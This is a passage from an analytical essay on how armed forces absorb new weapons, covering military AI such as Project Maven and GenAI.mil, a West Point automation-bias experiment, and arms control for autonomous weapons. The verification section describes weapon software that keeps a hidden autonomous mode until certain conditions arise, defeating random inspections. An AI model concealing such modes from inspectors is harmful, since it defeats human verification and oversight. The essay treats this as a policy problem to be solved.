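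### Whether a separate branch helped

A separate organisation helped American naval aviation, because its bureau had money and people that battleship officers could not take away, but it hurt British naval aviation, because a rival service owned the aircraft. Gabel argues that having a separate tank destroyer force also did harm, by encouraging the older arms to ignore their own part in fighting tanks.

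Some separate units were useful because they were temporary. Britain's Machine Gun Corps taught the army to use machine guns and then disbanded. The American 11th Air Assault Division worked out how to fight with helicopters, and a regular division then replaced it.

Separate organisations worked best when they focused on developing methods and specialists while the older arms also had the weapon, or when the new units contained all the arms they needed, as panzer divisions did. Problems followed when the new branch had a monopoly on the weapon or planned to fight alone. Ukraine and Russia have avoided a monopoly so far, since most of their drones belong to ordinary units. Whether their drone branches last probably depends on how hard the work is to teach, which is why infantry battalions could take over machine guns in 1922 but not tanks.

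### Limits of the comparison

Seven cases are too few to separate six explanations, especially since several causes usually acted together. Ukraine had a war, civilian pressure, a shortage of shells and a cheap new weapon all at once. The better evidence comes from pairs in which similar weapons went to different owners: tanks in France and Germany, carriers in the United States and Britain, and large drones in the US Army and Air Force. These pairs suggest that the owner affects design, crews and careers. They are weaker evidence on whether the older arm eventually disappears.

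The drone cases are also not independent. Russia created its branch after watching Ukraine's, and both influenced the Senate committee that proposed an American command. If all three countries turn out to be wrong, they may be wrong for the same reason.

Hindsight is a bigger problem. Kuo cites a review of the field that found scholars study almost only reforms that made armies more effective. Rosen looked for harmful changes in the American military and reported "no clear-cut cases of bad innovation", although Gabel's study of the tank destroyers had appeared six years before his book and the pentomic division was three decades old. Rosen might exclude the tank destroyers as a hasty wartime measure and the pentomic division because it never fought, but exclusions like these remove most of the failures.

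Comparing only the famous cases can mislead. Suppose 40 new weapons begin as helpers to an older arm and four of them replace it. A historian who studies only those four will find that all of them began as helpers, and may conclude that starting as a helper is a sign that a weapon will replace the older arm, even though only one in ten of the helpers did.

The twelve American division redesigns are a less selective sample, because the Combat Studies Institute included the failures. The army abandoned at least three of them: the pentomic division, the high-technology division and a mixed division of tanks and helicopters tested from 1971 to 1974. It merged a fourth into a later study before the tests were complete. Redesigning a division is different from adopting a weapon, so the proportion does not apply directly to weapons, but it suggests that failure is much more common than the famous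 cases imply.

As with the carrier, the result also depends on the date at which it is judged. Guided bombs were a specialist's tool in 1985 and standard equipment in 2003. The last three rows of the table describe December 2026, when Ukraine is still at war and the American command does not yet exist. Once at peace, Ukraine might cut its infantry for good, or close its drone branch once every battalion can do the work.

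## What the cases predict for military AI

Artificial intelligence is mostly software, unlike the weapons in the seven cases, which were physical objects that an officer could count and assign to a unit. A headquarters can install AI on computers it already owns and use the same model to sort drone video and draft a budget. Horowitz therefore called AI broader than a missile, a submarine or a tank.

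Private companies build the leading models, sell them to civilians and release new versions every few months. The models can also fail in ways that older weapons do not. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) explains that accuracy can drop sharply in conditions missing from the training data, so software that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. Operators often cannot see why a model made a choice, and its performance can drift after it enters service. Unlike a naval gun, which stayed the same for years after testing, a model needs testing again after each update.

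### The comparison with electricity

Most research on military innovation concerns single weapons. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) instead compares AI with electricity, which economists call a general-purpose technology. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and brings most of its benefits when people change other things to suit it. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Industry had its first dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing until the 1920s.

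Armed forces were just as slow to adopt electricity. The French used searchlights against the Prussians besieging Paris in 1870–71, and the forts of New York harbour got dynamos to power theirs in 1898. Russia jammed Japanese radio in 1904. By 1914 about half of the British battle fleet could fire its guns together from a central position. Electricity did not spread through most kinds of military work until the Second World War, some 70 years after the first searchlights.

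Electricity made existing guns, ships and forts work better, and no fighting arm lost its main task to it. Existing branches absorbed it almost everywhere, though armed forces occasionally added a new one, as the British army did in 1920 when it separated its signallers from the engineers to form the Royal Corps of Signals.

Ding and Dafoe also argue that such a technology favours armed forces with a strong civilian industry behind them. Russia pioneered jamming but could not build on that lead, and as late as 1930 it had only just reached the electricity output per person that Britain had in 1910. Horowitz had suggested that commercial development could instead spread AI quickly and narrow the gap between armed forces. Both could be right at different stages, since it is easier to buy access to a chatbot than to reorganise a headquarters around one.

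The comparison rests on one technology, electricity, which needed generators and wires that took decades to install, so it is better evidence about how broad AI's effects might be than about when they might occur.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video. In 2022 an official blamed Congress for delaying the project's transfer to new owners (Demarest 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). In May 2024 the data company Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the resulting product, the Maven Smart System, to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

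Maven now combines satellite images, drone video, troop records and supply data for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Since 1 October, Marines at every level have been able to get accounts through their existing commands (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, according to an official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), but none of the sources mentions a unit that closed because of it.

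Maven's largest test was the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The two countries hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

An earlier comparison suggests that AI could reduce the size of staffs. Before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven software to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with 20 people instead of more than 2,000 (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin 2026, in *What is Human in Judgment*). The comparison somewhat overstates the savings in staff, because it leaves out the people who built and maintain the software.

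On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 123 children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Despite its headline, the review reportedly blamed a combination of old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Central Command, which ran the war, then tightened its targeting procedures and used more AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*.

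By late November the war was continuing, and Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (quoted in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). A count of targets, like the hit rates of the F-117 in 1991, measures how fast or how accurately a force attacks, but not whether the attacks achieved anything.

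### The strategy of January 2026 and chatbots for staff

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" force. His memo set up seven projects (Department of War, 2026).

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI, and against it |
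| Agent Network | AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulations of combat |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Deterrence through changing pressure on an adversary |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial AI models for all three million staff |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work |

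Hegseth wanted the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the match between what an AI does and what its users intend). Exercises without meaningful use of AI would face a funding review.

The memo applies civilian pressure of the kind Posen describes, but it makes only modest organisational changes. It required each service chief and combatant commander to name one person to lead the integration of AI. It offers special pay to attract technical talent, but it creates no branch and reserves no commands for AI specialists, so Rosen would expect the older arms to stay in charge.

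The chatbots spread fastest. When the administration took office, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, and by September 2026 it had reached 1.7 million people, about 500,000 of whom used it almost every day (Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Other counts conflict with these: Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported 1.5 million daily users in June, and Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported more weekly users than Harper's total. Harper's numbers are the most useful because they separate people who have tried the service from those who depend on it.

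### Disputes with suppliers

AI companies usually attach usage policies to their models, so a supplier can object to a military use that the law allows. Google let its contract for Project Maven lapse after thousands of its employees protested in 2018. Hegseth's memo told officials to use models without such restrictions and to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days (by early July 2026).

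The dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came to a head in February. The company refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. At the end of August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini.

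The closest older parallel to this dispute is the Royal Navy's dependence on aircraft that the RAF owned, but the Navy had no other source of aircraft, while the Pentagon had several suppliers. One company's refusal can therefore delay a military use but probably cannot prevent it. A limit shared by all the leading companies would be much harder to get around.

### Would officers follow bad advice?

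Officers advised by software may accept wrong advice (automation bias) or reject good advice (algorithm aversion). Kahn and colleagues tested for both errors in May 2025 with 236 of the 529 cadets they invited at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

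Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answers. The experimenters said the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, and described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing. The main comparison uses the five easier rounds, in which everyone could see enough to work out the answer.

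| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not act on correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages are shares of all these rounds, including those in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and knowledge of AI.

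The last row probably overstates how often people reject good advice. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). The table has 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the correct advice matched the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues also warn that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

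More encouragingly, cadets paid attention to testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had been thoroughly tested and in 4.6 percent when it had not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' training may explain this, but so might the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys or the cadets' much greater skill at the task, in which they scored 77 percent in practice against 52 percent for the public.

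The experiment is also easier than real targeting in an important way, because participants formed their own opinion before they saw the advice. An officer reviewing targets proposed by software has no first answer to defend, and may have hundreds more to check. If 1 percent of 13,000 proposed targets were wrong, reviewers as careful as the cadets would still approve 8.3 percent of the wrong ones, leading to about 11 mistaken strikes.

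### Three predictions

The older cases suggest different outcomes for three uses of AI. The tests below run for about five years, to the end of 2031, which is long enough to cover several budgets.

| Use | Expected outcome | Who would resist | Sign that the prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to staffs | Absorption by existing headquarters | Intelligence and targeting specialists; heads of large staff sections | A service abolishes a quarter of its headquarters posts and gives the work to software |
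| Autonomy added to existing platforms | Absorption by the branch that owns the platform | Remote pilots first, fighter pilots later | The US Air Force cuts its planned F-47 fighters and spends the money on uncrewed jets |
| Systems that do without the operator | Addition of small units; replacement in narrow jobs only | Officers who would lose units; commanders who answer for mistakes; some suppliers | In peacetime, a major military disbands an older arm's combat units and gives their main task to weapons that choose their own targets |

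Software that advises staffs resembles guided bombs fitted to existing aircraft. It helps people do a job they already have and leaves the commander in charge, so generals have little reason to object. Specialists have more reason, because skill at finding targets by hand may lose its value, as skill at dive-bombing did. They will probably still accept the software and argue that somebody has to check its work, which would be easier than refusing it. Minab has strengthened that argument. The 20-to-2,000 comparison shows that large staff cuts are possible, but armed forces seldom give up posts unless money or people run short. A cut would count against the prediction only if software took over the work, because the Pentagon can also cut staff to save money.

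The closest precedents for autonomy on existing platforms are the Air Force's uncrewed jets and drones that steer themselves for the last few hundred metres. Fighter pilots accept the jets because the pilots will direct them, and tank crews and ship's officers should likewise accept uncrewed escorts that they control. Remote pilots are in a weaker position because software could take over their main task and their field has few senior officers to defend it. They could be replaced even though their branch has otherwise absorbed the technology.

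Of the three uses, only systems that find and attack targets without an operator could take over an older arm's whole task, as carrier aircraft did. They are also the least proven. Officers will object partly because they would lose units, but also for sound reasons, since a model that worked on one front may fail on the next and a commander has to answer for the result. The easiest compromise is to create new units, such as the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Replacement is most likely where armed forces already lack people, as with drone pilots in Ukraine, or in jobs that are too fast for a person, such as shooting down incoming missiles. Any treaty that restricts these weapons would slow replacement further.

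### The speed of AI progress

One objection is that the older cases are a poor guide because AI improves much faster than any earlier weapon. The US Navy held its competitions for new torpedo aircraft five years apart, so officers had time to learn what each model could do. In a similar period, AI went from writing passable paragraphs to doing long pieces of skilled work on its own. The tank differed from the carrier in that it could not do an older arm's whole task. If a service reaches the same judgment about an AI weapon, that judgment may be out of date before the service finishes its study.

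The second part of the objection is more serious. In every earlier case, officers decided what to do with the new weapon, and their interests explain much of the outcome. AI can also do the work behind such decisions. Pentagon officials already use it to write reports to Congress (Hale (2026), *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*), and Maven now helps with budgeting (Edwards (2026), *Cameron Stanley*). AI could soon write an analysis recommending that a tank battalion be disbanded, based on an AI simulation and an exercise graded by software. A colonel who wanted to resist would have to find the flaw in the analysis without the staff who once did such work. Officers would still sign the decision, but their interests would shape it much less.

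Armed forces tend to change slowly, for reasons that have little to do with how capable the technology is. Half a million people used GenAI.mil almost daily in September 2026, but they worked in the same offices under the same commanders as before, much as factory owners first put electric motors into buildings designed for steam. Officers also share the decisions with Congress, which controls the money and the promotion laws. Courtney points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the 30-day rule for new models has to coexist with binding requirements in the 2026 defence act.

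Physical limits also slow adoption. The department cannot train models on classified data in ordinary commercial data centres, so it needs secure ones of its own. In September it was still asking Congress to fund them. Stanley said that the rush to put AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity".

This reply is convincing about force structure, because a tank battalion has soldiers, a base and a member of Congress who wants to keep it, and a better AI model changes none of that in a year. It is less convincing about headquarters, where the number of Maven users doubled in nine months and no branch had to give anything up first. AI can also do part of the reorganising, for example by writing the software that connects old systems, whereas electricity could not redesign a factory. War would shorten the delay further, as it did for Ukraine's drone branch.

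After the Minab disaster, which reviewers blamed partly on too much reliance on AI, Central Command added more AI to the checking. Each such step is reasonable if the software catches errors that tired people miss, but a headquarters could hand over its main task through many such steps without ever deciding to. The prediction about staffs is therefore the least secure of the three.

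## What absorption and replacement mean for arms control

Arms control means agreements between states to limit their weapons or how they use them. Armed forces decide where to put a new weapon for their own reasons, but the decision affects whether an agreement can cover it. Outsiders can look for the bases, budget and staffing table of a weapon that has its own branch, but they may find nothing to see if existing branches have absorbed it.

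An arms control agreement needs four things. The parties have to define the object it limits. They need something to count, or at least an act that clearly did or did not happen. They need a way to verify that the others comply. And they have to be willing to give the weapon up, which usually means that each values the others' restraint more than its own extra weapons.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

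In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, half of them still under construction. He then proposed scrapping 19 British and 17 Japanese ships, which brought the total to almost 1.9 million tons. In February 1922 five countries signed a treaty close to this plan. They agreed to build no new battleships or battlecruisers for ten years, with a few exceptions, and accepted limits on total tonnage.

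| Country | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons |
| Britain | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons |
| Japan | 315,000 tons | 81,000 tons |
| France | 175,000 tons | 60,000 tons |
| Italy | 175,000 tons | 60,000 tons |

The treaty defined a capital ship as any warship, other than a carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or had a gun with a caliber above eight inches. The parties agreed to measure a ship's displacement when it was ready for sea, with its crew and ammunition aboard but no fuel.

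The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 provided for no inspectors. Each government told the others when it began a ship and how large the ship would be. A battleship took about three years to build in a port, where foreign attachés and journalists could follow the work. No navy built a battleship in secret, though Italy and Japan cheated by building several cruisers well over the permitted 10,000 tons.

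All the main parties had reasons to stop building. Congress was reluctant to pay for more battleships, Britain was in debt after the war, and the navy took about a third of Japan's national budget. Britain and the United States also promised not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made a smaller fleet easier for Japan to accept. Naval officers were less willing to stop building. The US Navy's General Board wanted to finish the ships already under construction, but Hughes overruled it. In the Japanese delegation, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō accepted the ratio over the objections of his chief naval adviser, Katō Kanji.

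The treaty helped the carrier in two ways. It let navies convert hulls they would otherwise have scrapped, and it set carrier ceilings far above what anyone then had. The United States converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, France converted the battleship *Béarn*, and Japan converted the battlecruiser *Akagi* and the battleship *Kaga*, which both later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. In 1922 most admirals still used carriers to help the battle line, so the negotiators had little reason to limit them strictly. They put the tightest limits on battleships, which were about to lose their main task.

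The carrier ceiling eventually mattered too. The *Lexington* and *Saratoga* counted as 33,000 tons each, which left the US Navy 69,000 tons for other carriers. It used about 54,500 tons on the *Ranger*, *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*. The *Wasp* had to fit into the remaining 14,500 tons or so, which made it smaller and weaker than the *Yorktown*.

Navies spent much of their remaining money on cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, so all five navies built ships up to the limit. Carriers under 10,000 tons did not count toward its limits, and Japan designed the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons to use the gap. In 1930 a second treaty, signed in London, closed that gap and capped the American, British and Japanese cruiser fleets. Japanese officers who had resented the ratio since 1922 gained influence, and in December 1934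 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

### Why checking can expose too much

The Washington Naval Treaty was unusual because the parties could check compliance with little risk to their security. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why rivals seldom agree to arm less, even though both could save money by doing so. They attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating, but they can also reveal where weapons are and how to defeat them. If any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side would endanger the other, the two sides cannot reach an agreement.

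In Iraq in the 1990s, inspectors searching for banned weapons needed access to the guarded sites on which Saddam Hussein's own safety depended, and Iraq's enemies could use what the inspectors learned there. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union refused to let foreign inspectors into its missile bases, and the first agreement on strategic missiles came in 1972, when satellites could count silos from orbit. The treaty exposed little that was new because the satellites were already photographing the silos.

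Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument to technology with civilian uses in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They ask how easily an inspector can distinguish military uses from civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to distinguish, and a close look exposes many other things when the technology is deeply integrated. They expect agreement to be least likely when both problems are present.

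A battleship was easy to tell from a passenger liner, and inspecting one would have revealed little about the army. AI is harder to inspect on both counts. The same kind of software can drive a delivery van or guide a missile, and inspecting military AI could reveal much about the rest of the force. Absorption makes the second problem worse because it spreads AI through every tank, ship and headquarters, while a separate drone force keeps it in a few places.

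### What an inspector could count

Suppose a treaty allows each country 500 autonomous weapons. Country A keeps all of its autonomous weapons in a separate drone force with four bases. An inspector visits every three months, counts the launchers, and compares the total with the force's staffing table, its budget and the output of its training school. To cheat, the country needs extra launchers, people to maintain them and buildings to hide them in. If it can add 50 a month, it has at most 150 extra by the next visit. It may hide some elsewhere, but a satellite or an informer could find each hiding place. The inspector learns where the bases are, but a rival probably knows that already.

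Country B has no such force. It owns 5,500 missiles and armed vehicles in ordinary units, and it declares that 500 of them can choose their own targets while the other 5,000 need a human operator. The two groups look the same, and a software update could make the 5,000 autonomous overnight, so the inspector can count all 5,500 correctly and still not know whether Country B is complying.

The inspector could examine the software on a random sample. Suppose the country has secretly updated 250 of the 5,000, or 5 percent. If every check of an updated weapon exposes the update, the chance of catching at least one in n checks is approximately:

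1 − 0.95ⁿ

Sixty checks give a 95 percent chance of detection. But software can keep a mode hidden until certain conditions arise. If a check exposes the hidden mode only one time in ten, the formula becomes 1 − 0.995ⁿ, so sixty checks give a 26 percent chance and the inspector needs about 600 for 95 percent. Each check also shows a foreign official how the weapon recognises targets and copes with jamming, so Country B would refuse for the reason Coe and Vaynman describe.

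Some technical measures would help. The country could give the inspector a digital fingerprint of its approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. The inspector could then confirm that a missile still carries the approved version without reading the software. Somebody would still have to establish once what the approved version does, and the country could load another version after the visit. A physical part that prevents firing without a radio signal from a person would be easier to check, but jamming would block that signal, and the main reason to want autonomy is to keep weapons working under jamming.

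Older treaties dealt with a similar problem by counting platforms regardless of what was inside them. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, because telling the two apart was too difficult. The same rule would count all 5,500 of Country B's weapons as autonomous. That would be easy to check, but no army would accept a limit of 500 on everything it can update.

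The real drone forces fall between the two countries. Ukraine's and Russia's branches have commanders, brigades and published staffing plans, but nearly all their drones have pilots, so counting their people or aircraft would not measure autonomy. About two-thirds of Ukraine's drones are also outside its branch. The numbers are also much larger than in 1922. Russia makes an estimated 19,000 quadcopters a day, so 500 drones are less than an hour's production.

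A definition based on what the weapon does would not remove the difficulty. The American definition covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without further help from an operator. Critics object, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues report, that this includes naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, and that some attack drones switch between seeking human approval and acting alone, depending on the mission. They would instead single out systems that depend on machine learning and help to decide on the use of force, with or without human oversight. This test suits a government reviewing its own weapons, but a foreign inspector would need access to the software to apply it.

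### The talks in Geneva and New York

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties can add protocols on particular weapons, such as the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people. They decide by consensus, so one government can block any decision.

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft parts of an "instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair produced a "rolling text" and revised it after each round. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and more than 70 did so in September 2026. The experts agreed on a final text that month, but campaigners complained that the United States, Russia and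 their allies had tried to weaken it, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

At a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, the parties were still to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. The Ireland-led proposal, which 50 states backed in October, would have had experts negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol the same year. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, lists France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico among the 50. Britain did not join them. Israel, Russia and the United States opposed a timetable.

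*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the account is specific about the wording. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the key words were in square brackets, marking them as disputed. On Friday a vaguer "framework protocol" appeared, and during the night it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone.

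The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an instrument, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

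The UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, has been much more favourable, though its resolutions are not binding. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The draft of the 2025 resolution asked the CCW parties to finish their text "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another resolution with 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has been broad and almost unchanged for three years, and the few determined opponents include two of the largest military powers.

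Russia maintains that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and that any rules must take account of states' defence interests. It voted against the Assembly's resolution in 2024, together with Belarus and North Korea. The United States prefers voluntary norms and wants to leave controls to each country. It supported that resolution and opposed the next one.

China abstained in 2024 (Human Rights Watch, 2024). It has said that it would accept a ban, but it defines an unacceptable weapon very narrowly, as one that has several features at once, including that nobody can stop it after launch and that it learns in ways its makers did not expect. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise a definition of this kind because it leaves out most weapons in use or close to use. China could sign a ban on those terms without giving up anything.

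Ukraine also abstained in 2024, as did Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states. All of them are close to the war and have an obvious reason to hesitate over a rule that Russia might ignore. In Løvold's account of the conference, Russia and the United States did the weakening, and neither China nor Ukraine appears as an obstacle.

On the other side, Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand pressed hardest for a binding protocol, JURIST reports. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it, which is a looser standard than a promise to sign. Supporters could take the text out of the CCW and negotiate among themselves, as others did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Russia, China and the United States never joined that ban. Without them, a treaty on autonomous weapons would bind mainly the countries that worry others least, although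 it might still make the weapons harder to sell and use openly.

### Does a separate branch help negotiators?

Country A suggests that arms control advocates should welcome drone branches and commands, because these give them something to limit and one officer in charge who can answer questions about it. But that officer also has a budget to defend. The planned American Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start work by October 2027, about a year before the Geneva experts finish. By the time they do, Congress could be hearing from a four-star officer whose command would shrink under a strict treaty.

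The naval precedent supports this worry. Battleship officers in the United States and Japan opposed the 1922 limits, and civilian leaders or a senior admiral had to overrule them. In Japan the overruled officers kept their careers and eventually got the treaty reversed.

The autonomous-weapons talks, however, do not support the idea that branches cause governments to resist arms control. UN General Assembly records show that Russia's delegate announced a vote against the first resolution on the subject in 2023, at least a year before the Russian drone branch existed. The United States changed its vote in 2025, well before Hegseth announced the new command. Ukraine, which had the oldest drone branch of the three, abstained. Military need and distrust of the other side explain these positions better than the interests of drone officers do. A branch may harden a government's position later,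 but the talks so far provide no test of that.

Absorption did not prevent the mine ban either. Anti-personnel mines had no branch of their own, because engineers and infantry laid them as one task among many. More than 150 countries still gave them up, since governments could collect and destroy them and few generals thought they would lose a war without them. That judgment changed as the threat grew, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave the treaty and Ukraine moved to suspend it. This suggests that an army's willingness to give up a weapon matters more than whether the weapon has its own branch. But when armed forces absorb a weapon that is software, governments have no separate physical object to collect and destroy, and the mine ban depended on having one.

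Existing law still covers a weapon after ordinary units absorb it. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and take precautions before an attack. They are responsible for the weapons under their command whether a person or a program aims them. A drone company in an infantry brigade comes under the brigade's existing commander, legal advisers and rules for opening fire. A new force would need its own. Most countries have also promised to review whether each new weapon is legal before adopting it.

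This protection has two weaknesses. Officials may not treat a software update as a new weapon, so a missile could become autonomous without a new review. Responsibility is also hard to assign when many people contribute to a failure. A court could find it difficult to convict one officer after a strike with as many reported causes as the one on the school in Minab. Treaty supporters therefore argue that the laws of war need more rules to keep people in control.

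### Limits on numbers and rules on use

| | Limits on numbers | Rules on use |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Battleship tonnage, 1922 | Ban on using poison gas, 1925 |
| What the parties check | Objects, in peacetime | Acts, mostly after they happen |
| Main risk of checking | Reveals bases and designs | Reveals less, but often comes too late |
| Effect of absorption | Nothing distinct to count | The rule still covers every unit |
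| Most likely failure | Money moves to whatever the treaty left out | A side breaks the rule when it becomes costly |

Rules on use suit software better, because they do not depend on finding the weapon in advance. A rule could forbid autonomous attacks on people, or allow them only against warships and radars within a set area and time. Investigators could check compliance through records. A log like the one Ukrainian drone crews keep could record who approved each target and when. The armed force would own the log and could alter it, but it could send a neutral body a digital fingerprint of each day's entries, which would make later changes detectable without revealing the contents.

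Countries have kept to some arms control rules in war and abandoned others. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas but let countries keep it, and Germany and Britain did not use gas against each other's troops in the Second World War although both had large stocks. In 1936 both had accepted a rule that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety. Germany abandoned that rule early in the war, and the United States abandoned it against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor.

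The political scientist Jeffrey Legro, in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), attributes the difference largely to the beliefs of the armed services. Armies disliked gas because it did not suit the way they wanted to fight, while the German navy had built its submarine force around attacking merchant ships. A simpler explanation is that each side feared retaliation with gas, whereas a submarine that surfaced to warn its target could easily be sunk. Under both explanations, autonomous weapons are closer to submarines than to gas. If a drone can attack by itself after jamming cuts it off from its pilot, a rule that requires a pilot makes it useless when it is most needed.

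Rules are more likely to last if they forbid things that armies can do without. The case for letting a machine choose which person to kill is weaker than the case for letting it finish an attack on a tank that a pilot has already picked. Banning only the first would probably weaken an army less than banning both.

The drone war is the main evidence for pessimism. Both sides in Ukraine expanded drone production rapidly while diplomats talked. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares the conditions for controlling AI with those for earlier arms control on eight points and judges them worse on most. In Dasdan's model, rivals who are each better off arming whatever the other does can still restrain themselves, but only if they interact repeatedly and can detect and punish cheating. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty could see a new battleship years before it was ready,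 but a software update may go undetected until it is used in an attack.

Numerical limits could still work for large, expensive platforms such as the US Air Force's planned uncrewed jets, because each jet needs an airfield, costs tens of millions of dollars and is visible from space. A ceiling could count every airframe regardless of its software, as the 1987 treaty did with missiles. But it would not limit the number of cheap drones, just as the Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers.
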